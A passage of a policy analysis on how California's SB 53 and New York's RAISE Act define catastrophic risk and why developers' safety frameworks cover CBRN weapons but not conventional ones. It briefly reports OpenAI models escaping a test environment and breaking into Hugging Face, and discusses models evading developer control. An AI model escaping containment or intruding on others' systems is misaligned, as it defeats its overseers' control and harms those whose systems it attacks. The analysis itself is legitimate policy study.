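# Weapons beyond CBRN in AI developers' safety frameworks under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

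## What the two laws define and what they require developers to publish

California and New York have each passed a law that requires the largest AI developers to write, publish and follow a document describing how they manage the risk of mass-casualty harm. California's law is Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom approved it on 29 September 2025, and it has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's law is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act). Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and a substantially changed version in March 2026, which applies from 1 January 2027.

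Both laws cover "frontier models", which are general-purpose AI models, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, whose training took more than a stated amount of computation. Most of the duties depend on how the laws define "catastrophic risk". A large developer must set thresholds for catastrophic risk, assess its models against them, reduce the risk and report on it. It can choose whether to examine risks outside that definition. Weapons appear in the definition once, in a list of four types: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

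Those four are usually abbreviated as CBRN. A chemical weapon harms through a toxic substance such as a nerve agent, and a biological weapon harms through a pathogen or toxin. A radiological weapon scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, and a nuclear weapon produces one. Any other weapon is conventional, including explosives, firearms, missiles and armed drones. Some organisations write CBRNE, with an E for explosives, but neither state's law does. Cyber tools belong to neither group, because the two laws deal with cyberattacks in a different clause. Neither law defines the four weapon types, so some cases are unclear. For example, a truck bomb packed with chlorine cylinders is an explosive device and arguably a chemical weapon too.

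### The definition, element by element

The definition in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) begins with a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a large harm. Because it lists more than deployment, the definition covers a model that only the company's own engineers use and, arguably, one that thieves copy from its servers. The model need not be the main cause of the harm, but the act leaves the courts to decide how much contribution counts as material.

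The harm has to be more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Deaths and serious injuries are counted together, so 20 people killed and 31 seriously injured would be enough. Property can be intangible, but a fall in a company's share value does not count.

The harm also has to arise from a single incident. If a model helped a hundred people commit unconnected shootings that each killed one person, the total would be twice the threshold, but no single shooting would meet it. The act doesn't define where one incident ends and the next begins, which could matter a good deal for a campaign of linked attacks.

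Then comes the part that does most of the work here. The incident must involve a frontier model doing one of three things:

- giving "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a CBRN weapon (the weapon clause);
- acting "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is either a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it (the autonomous-conduct clause);
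- evading the control of its developer or its user.

The weapon clause can apply even when people do the killing and the model only helps them, however closely they direct it. Whether it applies depends on the type of weapon and on whether the help is "expert-level", a term that has no definition. The clause covers making and releasing a weapon, but it is less clear whether it covers advice on hiding or transporting a finished one.

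The autonomous-conduct clause does not list weapons. A model's use of a drone, a car or a hospital's infusion pumps could fall under it if no human was meaningfully supervising and the act would have been one of the named crimes had a human committed it. Those crimes include theft by false pretence, so a large fraud that a model ran alone would qualify, but the short list omits arson and manslaughter.

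The words about a single incident and the three behaviours attached to them are best read as limiting both halves of the threshold, deaths and property damage. Because they directly follow the words about property damage, they could be read as limiting only that half. Any foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths would then be catastrophic, even if it came from a conventional weapon. But that reading would make the list of behaviours pointless for deaths, and a list that starts with weapons of mass destruction is plainly about deaths. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the law firm Skadden's summary of Illinois's near-identical law, treats the three behaviours as a limit on the whole term and describes the California and New York definitions the same way.

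The first of the definition's three exclusions removes risk from information in a model's output if people could already find much the same material in public, somewhere other than in the output of a foundation model (the act's term for a broadly trained, general-purpose model). The exclusion therefore covers chemistry textbook material that a model reproduces, even on nerve agents, but probably not an explanation of why a step in a user's synthesis keeps failing and how to fix it. It would also matter if a legislature added explosives to the list, since instructions for many simple explosives have been in print for decades.

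The second exclusion covers lawful activity of the federal government. Under a separate closing provision, the act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. The third exclusion covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute. It adds little, because the main definition already requires material contribution.

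Courts must construe the act liberally to carry out its purposes. That could help a state attorney general argue for a broad reading of "expert-level assistance" or "cyberattack", neither of which it defines. But it seems unlikely that a court could use this rule to add a fifth kind of weapon to the four the act lists.

California also has no regular procedure for revisiting the list in its definition of "catastrophic risk". From 1 January 2027, the act requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine who has to comply. That annual review does not cover "catastrophic risk". The legislature can amend that definition at any time, but no agency is assigned to recommend changes to it.

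### Who has to comply

A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so a company can exceed the threshold by further training a model that started below it. Anyone who has trained or begun to train such a model is a frontier developer.

Large frontier developers, whose revenue combined with their affiliates' exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, have heavier duties, and only they must publish a framework. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The act's whistleblower provisions repeat the definition of catastrophic risk but replace "frontier model" with "foundation model", so the staff they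 protect can also report dangers from models below the computing threshold.

SB 53 creates no register of covered companies, so outsiders have to work out who is bound from estimates of revenue and computing. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic and OpenAI as subject to the Illinois law, which uses the same revenue test. New York will soon have an official list for companies operating there, because its law requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement and the state to publish a list of those that have filed. The filing portal opened on 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), and the deadline is 1 January 2027.

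### What a framework and a transparency report must contain

SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A large developer must publish one on its website, and must comply with it on pain of a civil penalty. The document has to describe how the developer approaches ten matters:

1. building national and international standards and industry best practice into the framework;
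2. the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
3. the mitigations it applies in light of those assessments;
4. its review of assessments and mitigations before it releases a model or uses one extensively in-house;
5. its use of outside parties to examine risks and mitigations;
6. when it updates the framework, and when a modified model needs a fresh report;
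7. the protection of unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft and tampering;
8. spotting and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. internal governance that makes sure the company carries out the rest;
10. catastrophic risk from its own internal use of models, including models that get round oversight.

The items on thresholds, mitigations, outside testing and internal use all concern catastrophic risk. The act does not prescribe a particular test or the level at which a threshold should sit, so developers choose both. A developer could add a threshold for help with explosives, but the act does not require one. Only the first item might lead a developer to address conventional weapons. If an international standard came to treat them as a risk from frontier models, a developer would have to describe how it approaches incorporating such standards,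 though it could presumably describe an approach that left that part out.

Developers must review the framework at least once a year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The justification can help readers understand why a company added or dropped a category of risk.

The transparency report is a separate document, which developers must publish for each new or substantially modified frontier model by the day of release. Every frontier developer must state its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, forms of output, intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, how far third-party evaluators took part, and other steps they took under the framework. A developer may put all this in a system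 card or model card, the technical document that companies already tend to issue with a new model.

The item on restrictions may require a company to mention in the report that its terms of use forbid customers to build weapons, and such a ban can easily extend to guns and bombs. But the ban is a rule for customers, and the law does not require the company to report whether the model could help someone who broke it. The summaries of testing concern catastrophic risk.

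Some of what developers assess will never be public. A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must keep the full text for five years and, as far as those same concerns allow, describe the kind of material it removed and why. Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. Those summaries are exempt from public-records requests. If a published framework doesn't mention conventional weapons, that is decent evidence that the full framework doesn't cover them, but weaker evidence that the company has never tested for them.

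### New York's first definition and its replacement

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) originally used the term "critical harm" instead of California's wording, and the definition also differed in substance.

| | RAISE Act, first version | RAISE Act as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Term | Critical harm | Catastrophic risk |
| Deaths or serious injuries | 100 or more | More than 50 |
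| Damage | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Single incident | Not required | Required |
| Weapons | Creation or use of a CBRN weapon | Expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon |
| Conduct without human involvement | Any penal-law crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, or soliciting or aiding and abetting one | A cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft |
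| Evading control | Something to test for | A listed behaviour |
| Who must comply | Developers that had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Frontier developers with group revenue over $500 million |

The first version of the RAISE Act also prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended act has no such ban and relies on publication and reporting requirements, as California's law does.

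When Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, she objected in a memorandum that it "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). According to the law firm Davis Polk, her approval was conditional on the legislature passing agreed amendments that would bring the act closer to California's. She signed those amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

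The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, adopts California's definition of catastrophic risk, including its threshold, three behaviours, three exclusions and the phrase "expert-level assistance". Not all secondary accounts reflect the amendment. Levi and colleagues still give New York the first version's 100-person threshold and $100 million test for computing costs.

Both versions of New York's definition name the same four types of weapon. The new version drops the words about aiding and abetting, which might have covered a model that helped people commit an ordinary crime.

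The two states require nearly identical frameworks, and *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes them as identical. The ten topics are the same, but a California framework "describes how" the developer "approaches" each of them, while a New York one "describes in detail how" the developer "handles" it. On its face, New York's wording requires more, because a company can describe its approach in a paragraph of principles but would find it harder to describe how it handles a topic without saying what it does. No court or regulator has yet had to decide whether the difference matters. A cautious developer would write one document to the New York standard and use it in both states.

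New York's new oversight office, inside the Department of Financial Services, can make rules and consider extra reporting or publication requirements. From 2028, it must also produce a yearly report with any recommended updates to the act, which could include changes to the definition of catastrophic risk. The office will therefore have an official occasion to consider whether the definition should cover more than four kinds of weapon, which California's review does not provide.

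As of early December 2026, the RAISE Act has not yet required any developer to publish a framework. Developers published their existing frameworks under California's law, under another regime, or voluntarily.

Illinois has followed with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The text that passed the state senate defines catastrophic risk as California does, with the same four weapons, and Levi and colleagues describe the signed act in matching terms. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers need not publish a framework under it until 1 January 2028, when a yearly independent audit also becomes compulsory.

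### One death toll, three attacks

Suppose a criminal attack on a crowd in California kills 80 people. In each variant below, well over 50 people die in a single incident to which a frontier model materially contributed.

In the first case, a group of people uses the model to plan a bombing with conventional explosives, and it helps them choose the charge, the place and the hour. The weapon clause does not cover conventional explosives, however expert the help. The autonomous-conduct clause covers murder, and criminal law commonly treats a person who knowingly helps a murderer as guilty of murder too. But the clause also requires that no human meaningfully supervised or intervened, and here humans asked the questions, picked the target and set off the bomb. The model did not evade anyone's control either. If the group talked it past its safety training, the natural description is that the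 users evaded the developer's safeguards while the model did what they asked. The bombing kills 80 people, which meets the numerical threshold, but the risk of it happening is not a catastrophic risk under SB 53.

If the group instead made a chemical weapon with expert help from the model and released it in the same place, the weapon clause would apply. Human direction would no longer matter, because that clause has no condition about oversight. The developer's best remaining arguments would be that the help fell short of expert level or that the group could have found the same information in a library.

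In the third variant, the model directs a set of armed drones, selecting people and attacking them with no human deciding or watching. Drones, like explosives, are conventional weapons, so the weapon clause does not cover this attack or the bombing. The autonomous-conduct clause does cover the drone attack, because the same conduct by a human would be murder. If a member of the group had approved each strike, there would have been meaningful human intervention, and the drone attack would fall outside the definition, as the bombing does.

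Under New York's first version, none of the three attacks would have qualified, because 80 deaths is below the threshold of 100. With 120 dead, the chemical attack and the drone attack would both have qualified, and the bombing would have been arguable. A state lawyer could have argued that a chatbot answering by itself, with no employee involved, was aiding and abetting murder without meaningful human intervention. The developer would have replied that the user's typing counted as human intervention. The 2026 amendment removed the wording that allowed this argument.

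The same result holds for incident reporting. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, deaths or injuries from loss of control of a model or from unauthorised access to its weights, and certain kinds of deception by a model against its developer. The chemical attack and the drone attack are both reportable. The bombing is reportable only if the group was running a stolen copy of the model, because the provision on model weights applies whatever weapon caused the deaths.

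The definition therefore includes two kinds of catastrophic risk. The weapon clause applies regardless of how much control humans have over the model, but it covers only CBRN weapons. The clauses on autonomous conduct and evading control cover any means of killing, including conventional weapons, but only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight or escapes the control of its developer or user. A developer following the definition closely would thus have no legal reason to test whether its model helps people build conventional bombs when they ask it to, but would have some reason to consider what the model might do if it were left in charge of a drone or took charge of one against orders.

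## How a legal definition could shape or merely copy a framework

A developer with no legal duty to test whether its models help people build conventional weapons could still choose to run such tests. Two main hypotheses describe how the legal definition relates to that choice. Under the anchoring hypothesis, the definition causes developers to adopt the law's list of risks, or to keep a list that already matches it. Under the mirroring hypothesis, legislators copied a list that developers already used, and the law changed little.

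A developer's assessment portfolio is all the risk domains (categories of harm such as CBRN weapons or cyberattacks) for which it tests its models. Outsiders see the portfolio mostly through two kinds of document: compliance frameworks, which the law requires developers to publish, and voluntary frameworks, which are safety policies they publish by choice. Anthropic has the Frontier Compliance Framework and an older voluntary framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI has the Frontier Governance Framework, a compliance framework published in May 2026, and the older, voluntary Preparedness Framework.

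### What each hypothesis predicts

If anchoring is right, the domains that frameworks cover should move closer to the law's list after the law passes. A developer that had tested only for biological and chemical weapons would add radiological and nuclear ones, and a domain that the law omits would shrink or disappear. The wording of frameworks should also move closer to the law's, more so in compliance frameworks than in voluntary ones. A new section on autonomous extortion and theft would be strong evidence of anchoring, because those words come from the autonomous-conduct clause and few engineers would divide up the risks that way on their own.

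Some similarities in wording mean very little, though. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* documents the company's "protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which matches SB 53's definition of a framework. A lawyer would copy that phrase into a compliance document even if the company had not changed its tests. The size of the harms that a company tests for would be more informative. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* reserves the term "severe harm" for events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or that do economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, while SB 53's thresholds are 50 people and $1 billion. If OpenAI began testing for much smaller attacks after SB 53 passed, that would be a substantive change.

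If the legal definition merely mirrored existing frameworks, the frameworks should cover the same weapons domains before and after the law. The legislature's findings in SB 53 lend this view some support, since they describe publishing frameworks as a best practice that the major developers had "already voluntarily established". When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it wrote that the requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many other companies already followed. In December 2025 it described much of its new compliance framework as "an evolution of practices we've followed for years". These statements are decent evidence that the law copied the practice of writing frameworks, but weaker evidence that it copied the list of weapons in them. A company endorsing a bill also has a reason to present it as a modest step.

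The law could also matter without any domain changing. A company might test for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control in 2024 and still have the same three domains in 2027. If nobody there ever wanted a fourth, the mirroring explanation is right. But a safety team might have proposed one for explosives in 2026, and the company's lawyers might have stopped it because the law did not require it and publishing it would create a new obligation. In that case, the law would have kept the list short by removing the reason to add to it. The company would publish the same list either way.

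A stable list therefore cannot show which of these happened. That would require knowing what the company would have done without the law, which internal records or the testimony of former staff might reveal but published frameworks don't. SB 53 requires a published justification for each material change to a framework, but not for a decision against making one. The company's earlier habits are a partial clue. If it had added a domain every year or so and stopped when the law took effect, the law would be a plausible cause, although the company might instead have run out of risks it thought serious.

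Mirroring and anchoring can also both be true. Legislators may have copied the industry's list in 2025, and the law may have held developers to it since. The period just before Newsom signed SB 53 is not a clean baseline either, because developers already had a good idea of what a law might contain from SB 1047, a broader California bill he vetoed in 2024.

### What an added domain would cost

SB 53 sets a minimum that developers may exceed. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the act as relying on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it.

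But a developer that adds a domain must then follow what its framework says about it. If it doesn't, the state attorney general, and no one else, can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The developer also may not make a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance. The act excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, but this exception covers only statements, so it would not protect a developer that skipped a promised test.

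A developer that promises to test every new model for help with explosives must run the test and summarise it in the transparency report at each release, and it may commit a violation if staff forget. A developer that leaves explosives out of its framework has none of these duties and breaks no rule.

The $1 million penalty is small for companies of this size, at 0.2% of the law's $500 million revenue threshold. The act doesn't define what counts as a single violation, so penalties for repeated failures could add up, and the costs outside the act may be larger. *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports the view that consumers could use companies' disclosures as evidence in claims of unfair or deceptive trade practices.

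It's also unclear whether the penalty would apply to a domain the developer added. SB 53 defines a framework as protocols for catastrophic risks, which don't include a bombing that people plan and direct. A developer sued over a missed explosives test could argue that this part of the document isn't part of its legal framework. The state would answer that the developer published the whole document as its framework and must comply with all of it. A cautious lawyer would avoid the argument by putting the promise to test in a separate, voluntary framework.

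Both Anthropic and OpenAI have made it easy to test for a domain without including it in a compliance framework. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* leaves regulatory requirements that exceed or differ from it to separate documents. When OpenAI announced its compliance framework, it wrote that the Preparedness Framework includes "internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements". Fear of penalties therefore better explains why a company would leave a domain out of its compliance framework than why it would not test for that domain at all.

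A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, similarly argued that the ban on false statements gives companies a reason to say less about catastrophic risk, particularly in interviews and blog posts, where they aren't required to say anything. Another replied that the ban does more good than harm if companies must disclose enough detail anyway. That reply mostly doesn't hold for conventional weapons, because the law requires no disclosure about people using a model to build them or plan attacks with them. The ban also applies to fewer statements about these weapons, since it covers only statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the framework. A blog post on explosives would usually fall outside it, but a promise in the framework probably would not.

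Developers can limit the exposure by writing that they "may consider" a risk, or by promising to monitor it without naming a test. They can also drop a commitment later if they publish a justification. Enforcement is also uncertain. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

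Going further can also earn a company praise. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, praised OpenAI for "comparatively broad risk assessment" and urged Anthropic to set stronger safeguards for military use of its systems. A company that added a conventional-weapons domain could expect some similar praise. The legal exposure seems real but modest. It probably wouldn't stop an addition that the company's safety staff thought important, though it might stop one that nobody inside the company much wanted.

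### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

About six weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, made the first public accusation that a developer had broken the law. The accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in early February 2026.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The compliance framework did not exist yet, and the Midas Project treated the Preparedness Framework as the document that SB 53 made binding. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the group argued that a High rating required special safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. The group alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without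 them.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only where high cyber capability was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said the model had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests and that internal experts agreed, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for autonomous work, and that the company should have clarified its rules before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

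The High rating was partly a precaution. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the threshold. If it had waited for such evidence, the model would not have had the rating that the complaint relied on. A company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that cautious promises and cautious ratings both give critics something to enforce. They could also conclude that loose wording helps, because OpenAI's defence depended on it.

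The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty or ruling over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have followed. The dispute resumed in July, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…*, Nolan (2026) quoted Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, who argued that models able to do this clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. But the July incident involved later models, so it doesn't settle what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February.

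In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had breached SB 53 at least three times in 2026. By then OpenAI had published its compliance framework, which commits it to giving each new model a risk tier from one to three for cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no tiers in any of the four categories for the major models released after the framework. OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. The accusation centred on loss of control, which SB 53 covers, but OpenAI had also promised a tier for harmful manipulation, which is not in the state's definition. This is the nearest real case to the explosives example, because OpenAI faced criticism under California's law partly over a promise that the law did not require.

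The state did sue OpenAI in November 2026, but over the Hugging Face attack. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not SB 53's penalty section. SB 53 could still enter the case, because the unfair-competition law lets the state sue over business practices that break other statutes. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If that argument succeeds, a developer that moves a promise from its compliance framework to a voluntary one could still be held liable for breaking it.

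These disputes show that critics and the state can use a developer's published commitments against it. All of them concern cyberattacks, misalignment and loss of control, and none includes evidence that a developer considered a conventional-weapons domain and dropped it for fear of liability. The timing doesn't support anchoring either, because a complaint in February 2026 cannot have caused a framework from 2023 or 2025 to leave out explosives.

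### Other reasons a list might change or stay the same

The biggest complication is that the EU Code of Practice names its own set of systemic risks. OpenAI's compliance framework serves both SB 53 and the Code, so a domain could be added because of the Code alone. Harmful manipulation, which the Code names and SB 53 does not, is the obvious candidate. The law firm Steptoe advises companies to consider SB 53 and the EU AI Act together, and a company that does so may not know which law led to a given sentence in its framework.

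Developers also learn from each other and from shared industry guidance. Anthropic has written that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own, and that these voluntary standards helped inform SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU Code. If so, companies and legislators were drawing on the same earlier work. Their lists would look alike and share the same omissions even if no company changed a domain because of a law.

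Models also changed during the same period. OpenAI first rated a model High for cybersecurity about a month after SB 53 took effect. A framework that gave more space to cyberattacks in 2026 may have done so because the law mentions them, or because models had become much better at hacking.

Only a handful of companies are large enough to need a framework, and they read each other's documents, so five similar lists are not five independent pieces of evidence. Smaller frontier developers do not have to publish frameworks, so they could be a useful comparison group, but they have published too few documents to serve as one.

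## Where the list of risks came from: drafting history and developers' stated reasons

By the time Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, AI developers had been publishing safety frameworks for two years. Anthropic released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, which tracked cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. SB 53 can't have caused these early frameworks to leave out explosives, missiles and drones.

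The companies didn't invent the grouping either. On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that singled out models able to help non-experts make or use CBRN weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control. Those are close to the three behaviours in SB 53's definition. Military and civil-defence planners had used the term CBRN long before anyone applied it to chatbots. Companies and legislators may both have borrowed a federal category, so the similarity of their lists is weak evidence that legislators copied the companies.

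### The Seoul commitments and METR's comparisons

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks for severe risks, and four more joined later. They promised to set thresholds but did not agree on which risks the thresholds should cover.

METR, a research nonprofit that tests frontier models and helped develop the idea of these frameworks, has compared published ones since August 2024. In the March 2025 edition, METR (2025) noted that there was no consensus on how to decide what level of risk is acceptable. The December edition, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025), covers twelve companies and tabulates the threats in each policy. Six list CBRN weapons in full: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. OpenAI and Meta list biological and chemical weapons, Naver gives biochemical weapons as an example of misuse,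 and Magic and G42 list only biological weapons. Cohere lists no weapons, unless malware counts as one.

No company's entry includes conventional weapons. The table gives only main headings, so a policy could still mention explosives in passing. Some companies list risks well beyond mass casualties. NVIDIA includes unlawful discrimination at scale, and Cohere includes child sexual exploitation and insecure code. A focus on the gravest harms therefore can't explain why those two companies' entries omit explosives.

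The comparison also complicates the mirroring hypothesis, because the industry had no single list for legislators to copy. OpenAI tracked all four CBRN types in 2023, but by April 2025 it had moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a lower tier. If legislators had copied OpenAI's 2025 framework, SB 53 would name only chemical and biological weapons.

### The criteria developers give

The fullest account of how developers choose their risk domains is the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The Forum is an industry body, and its members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It argues that frameworks are most useful for risks with four features:

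- frontier AI makes the risk worse than existing tools, such as search engines, already do;
- the harm could be severe and on a large scale;
- there is a credible path to that harm, even if it is unlikely;
- the harm could be immediate, or irreversible once it begins.

The Forum found a consensus emerging around three domains: CBRN weapons, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour. Every member's framework covered at least two of them. The Forum expected the list to change as evidence accumulated, and suggested judging any new risk by the same four features. Conventional weapons do not appear in its report.

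OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has five criteria for a "Tracked Category", the tier that gets regular testing and safeguards. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and instantaneous or irremediable. Only measurability has no counterpart in the Forum's list. OpenAI acknowledged that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria, which is direct evidence that these companies borrow from each other.

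OpenAI also listed "relevant legal and policy mandates" among the things it may consider when it assesses which capabilities create a risk of severe harm. The company had therefore allowed for a law to influence its portfolio five months before SB 53 became law. This makes anchoring possible at OpenAI but doesn't show that it happened.

### How conventional weapons fare

Conventional weapons range from pipe bombs to cruise missiles, and the criteria treat them very differently.

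Most bombings would fall below OpenAI's severity threshold, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. The truck bomb that destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995 killed 168 people, far below OpenAI's threshold but more than three times SB 53's. The Forum sets a less exact threshold of severe harm to many people or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars.

But severity doesn't separate bombs from chemical weapons very well. The sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, also in 1995, injured thousands of people but killed fewer than 20. OpenAI wrote that biological threats are potentially more severe than chemical ones, and it prioritizes biological tests and uses them as indicators for both. The danger it attaches to its lower threshold for biology and chemistry is a significant rise in the "likelihood and frequency" of terrorist attacks with known agents, which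 doesn't require one enormous attack. If OpenAI counted bombings the same way, a model that made many more of them succeed could eventually contribute to thousands of deaths.

Bombs easily meet OpenAI's plausibility criterion, which requires a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm. People already attempt bombings regularly, sometimes with a chatbot's help. Police said that the man who blew up a truck outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives. The blast was small, so the case shows that people will use a model this way, but not that the result would be catastrophic. Nuclear weapons meet the criterion less easily, because an attacker also needs fissile material and specialised equipment.

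A company could probably measure help with explosives much as it measures help with pathogens. It could write expert questions about each stage of building a device, or compare novices who have the model with novices who don't. It could also give the model control of simulated drones. Measuring help with military warheads and guidance systems would be harder because much of the relevant information is classified or export-controlled. OpenAI met the same obstacle with nuclear weapons and responded by moving them to a list of "Research Categories", where it promised to keep studying the threat.

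The best reason to leave out simple bombs is that the risk they pose is not net new. An outcome is net new only if people could not achieve it with the tools available around 2021, without frontier AI. Printed instructions for basic explosives are much older than that, and OpenAI said after the Las Vegas explosion that the information ChatGPT had given the man was already public. Firearms do not meet this test for the same reason.

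But OpenAI's definition of net new also includes the scale of the outcome, who achieves it and what it costs. In 2021, a person with no engineering training could not build a guided missile or program a swarm of drones to find and attack people. If a model made that possible, the outcome would be net new. The Frontier Model Forum's example of added risk is a low-skilled group building chemical weapons that only well-resourced states could build before. The same reasoning applies to guided missiles. A developer would have to run tests to find out whether today's models give that much help.

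Requiring that harm be irreversible doesn't exclude any weapon that kills people. OpenAI requires harm that is felt immediately or that nobody could feasibly remedy, and deaths from an explosion meet both conditions. Unlike a bomb, a pathogen can keep spreading after its release, but neither OpenAI nor the Forum requires a threat to spread.

The criteria justify leaving out guns and home-made bombs, mostly because frontier AI adds little to what people could already do, but they don't justify leaving out conventional weapons as a whole. Whether they justify leaving out missiles and drone swarms depends on severity, specifically whether a small group with a model's help could kill thousands of people. A developer might reasonably conclude that it couldn't. Even then, the risk could belong among OpenAI's Research Categories, which are meant for capabilities that fail the main criteria but could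 still contribute to severe harm. The 2025 list includes nuclear and radiological weapons and several kinds of model autonomy, but no conventional weapons.

### No developer explains the omission

OpenAI explained its other changes. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons down because outsiders cannot fully study nuclear weapons without classified information and the physical barriers to building them are high. It removed persuasion because the risk did not fit the criteria and, in its view, needed society-wide solutions. Neither OpenAI's framework nor the Forum's report gives a similar explanation for conventional weapons.

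Some general remarks by OpenAI and Meta suggest where a company might deal with explosives, but they don't explain why explosives didn't qualify for its framework. OpenAI wrote that its wider safety work covers many harms below its severity threshold, and that it trains models to refuse "high-risk queries related to building weapons". The remark about refusals is in a passage on nuclear weapons, so it's unclear how many other weapons it covers. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers only chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control, and says it complements the company's efforts in other domains.

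Quite possibly, nobody ran the test. According to the Frontier Model Forum, analysts may start with a potentially catastrophic situation, such as the release of a biological weapon, and ask how frontier AI might contribute, or they may start with what a model can do and ask how someone could misuse it. An analyst might identify missiles as a risk by starting with a model's engineering skill, but never by starting with biological weapons.

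### SB 1047 and the California expert report

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit. In the version that the legislature passed that August, "critical harm" meant any of four things that a covered model caused or materially enabled:

- mass casualties from the creation or use of a CBRN weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
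- harm on the same scale from a model that acted with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a crime if a human did it;
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

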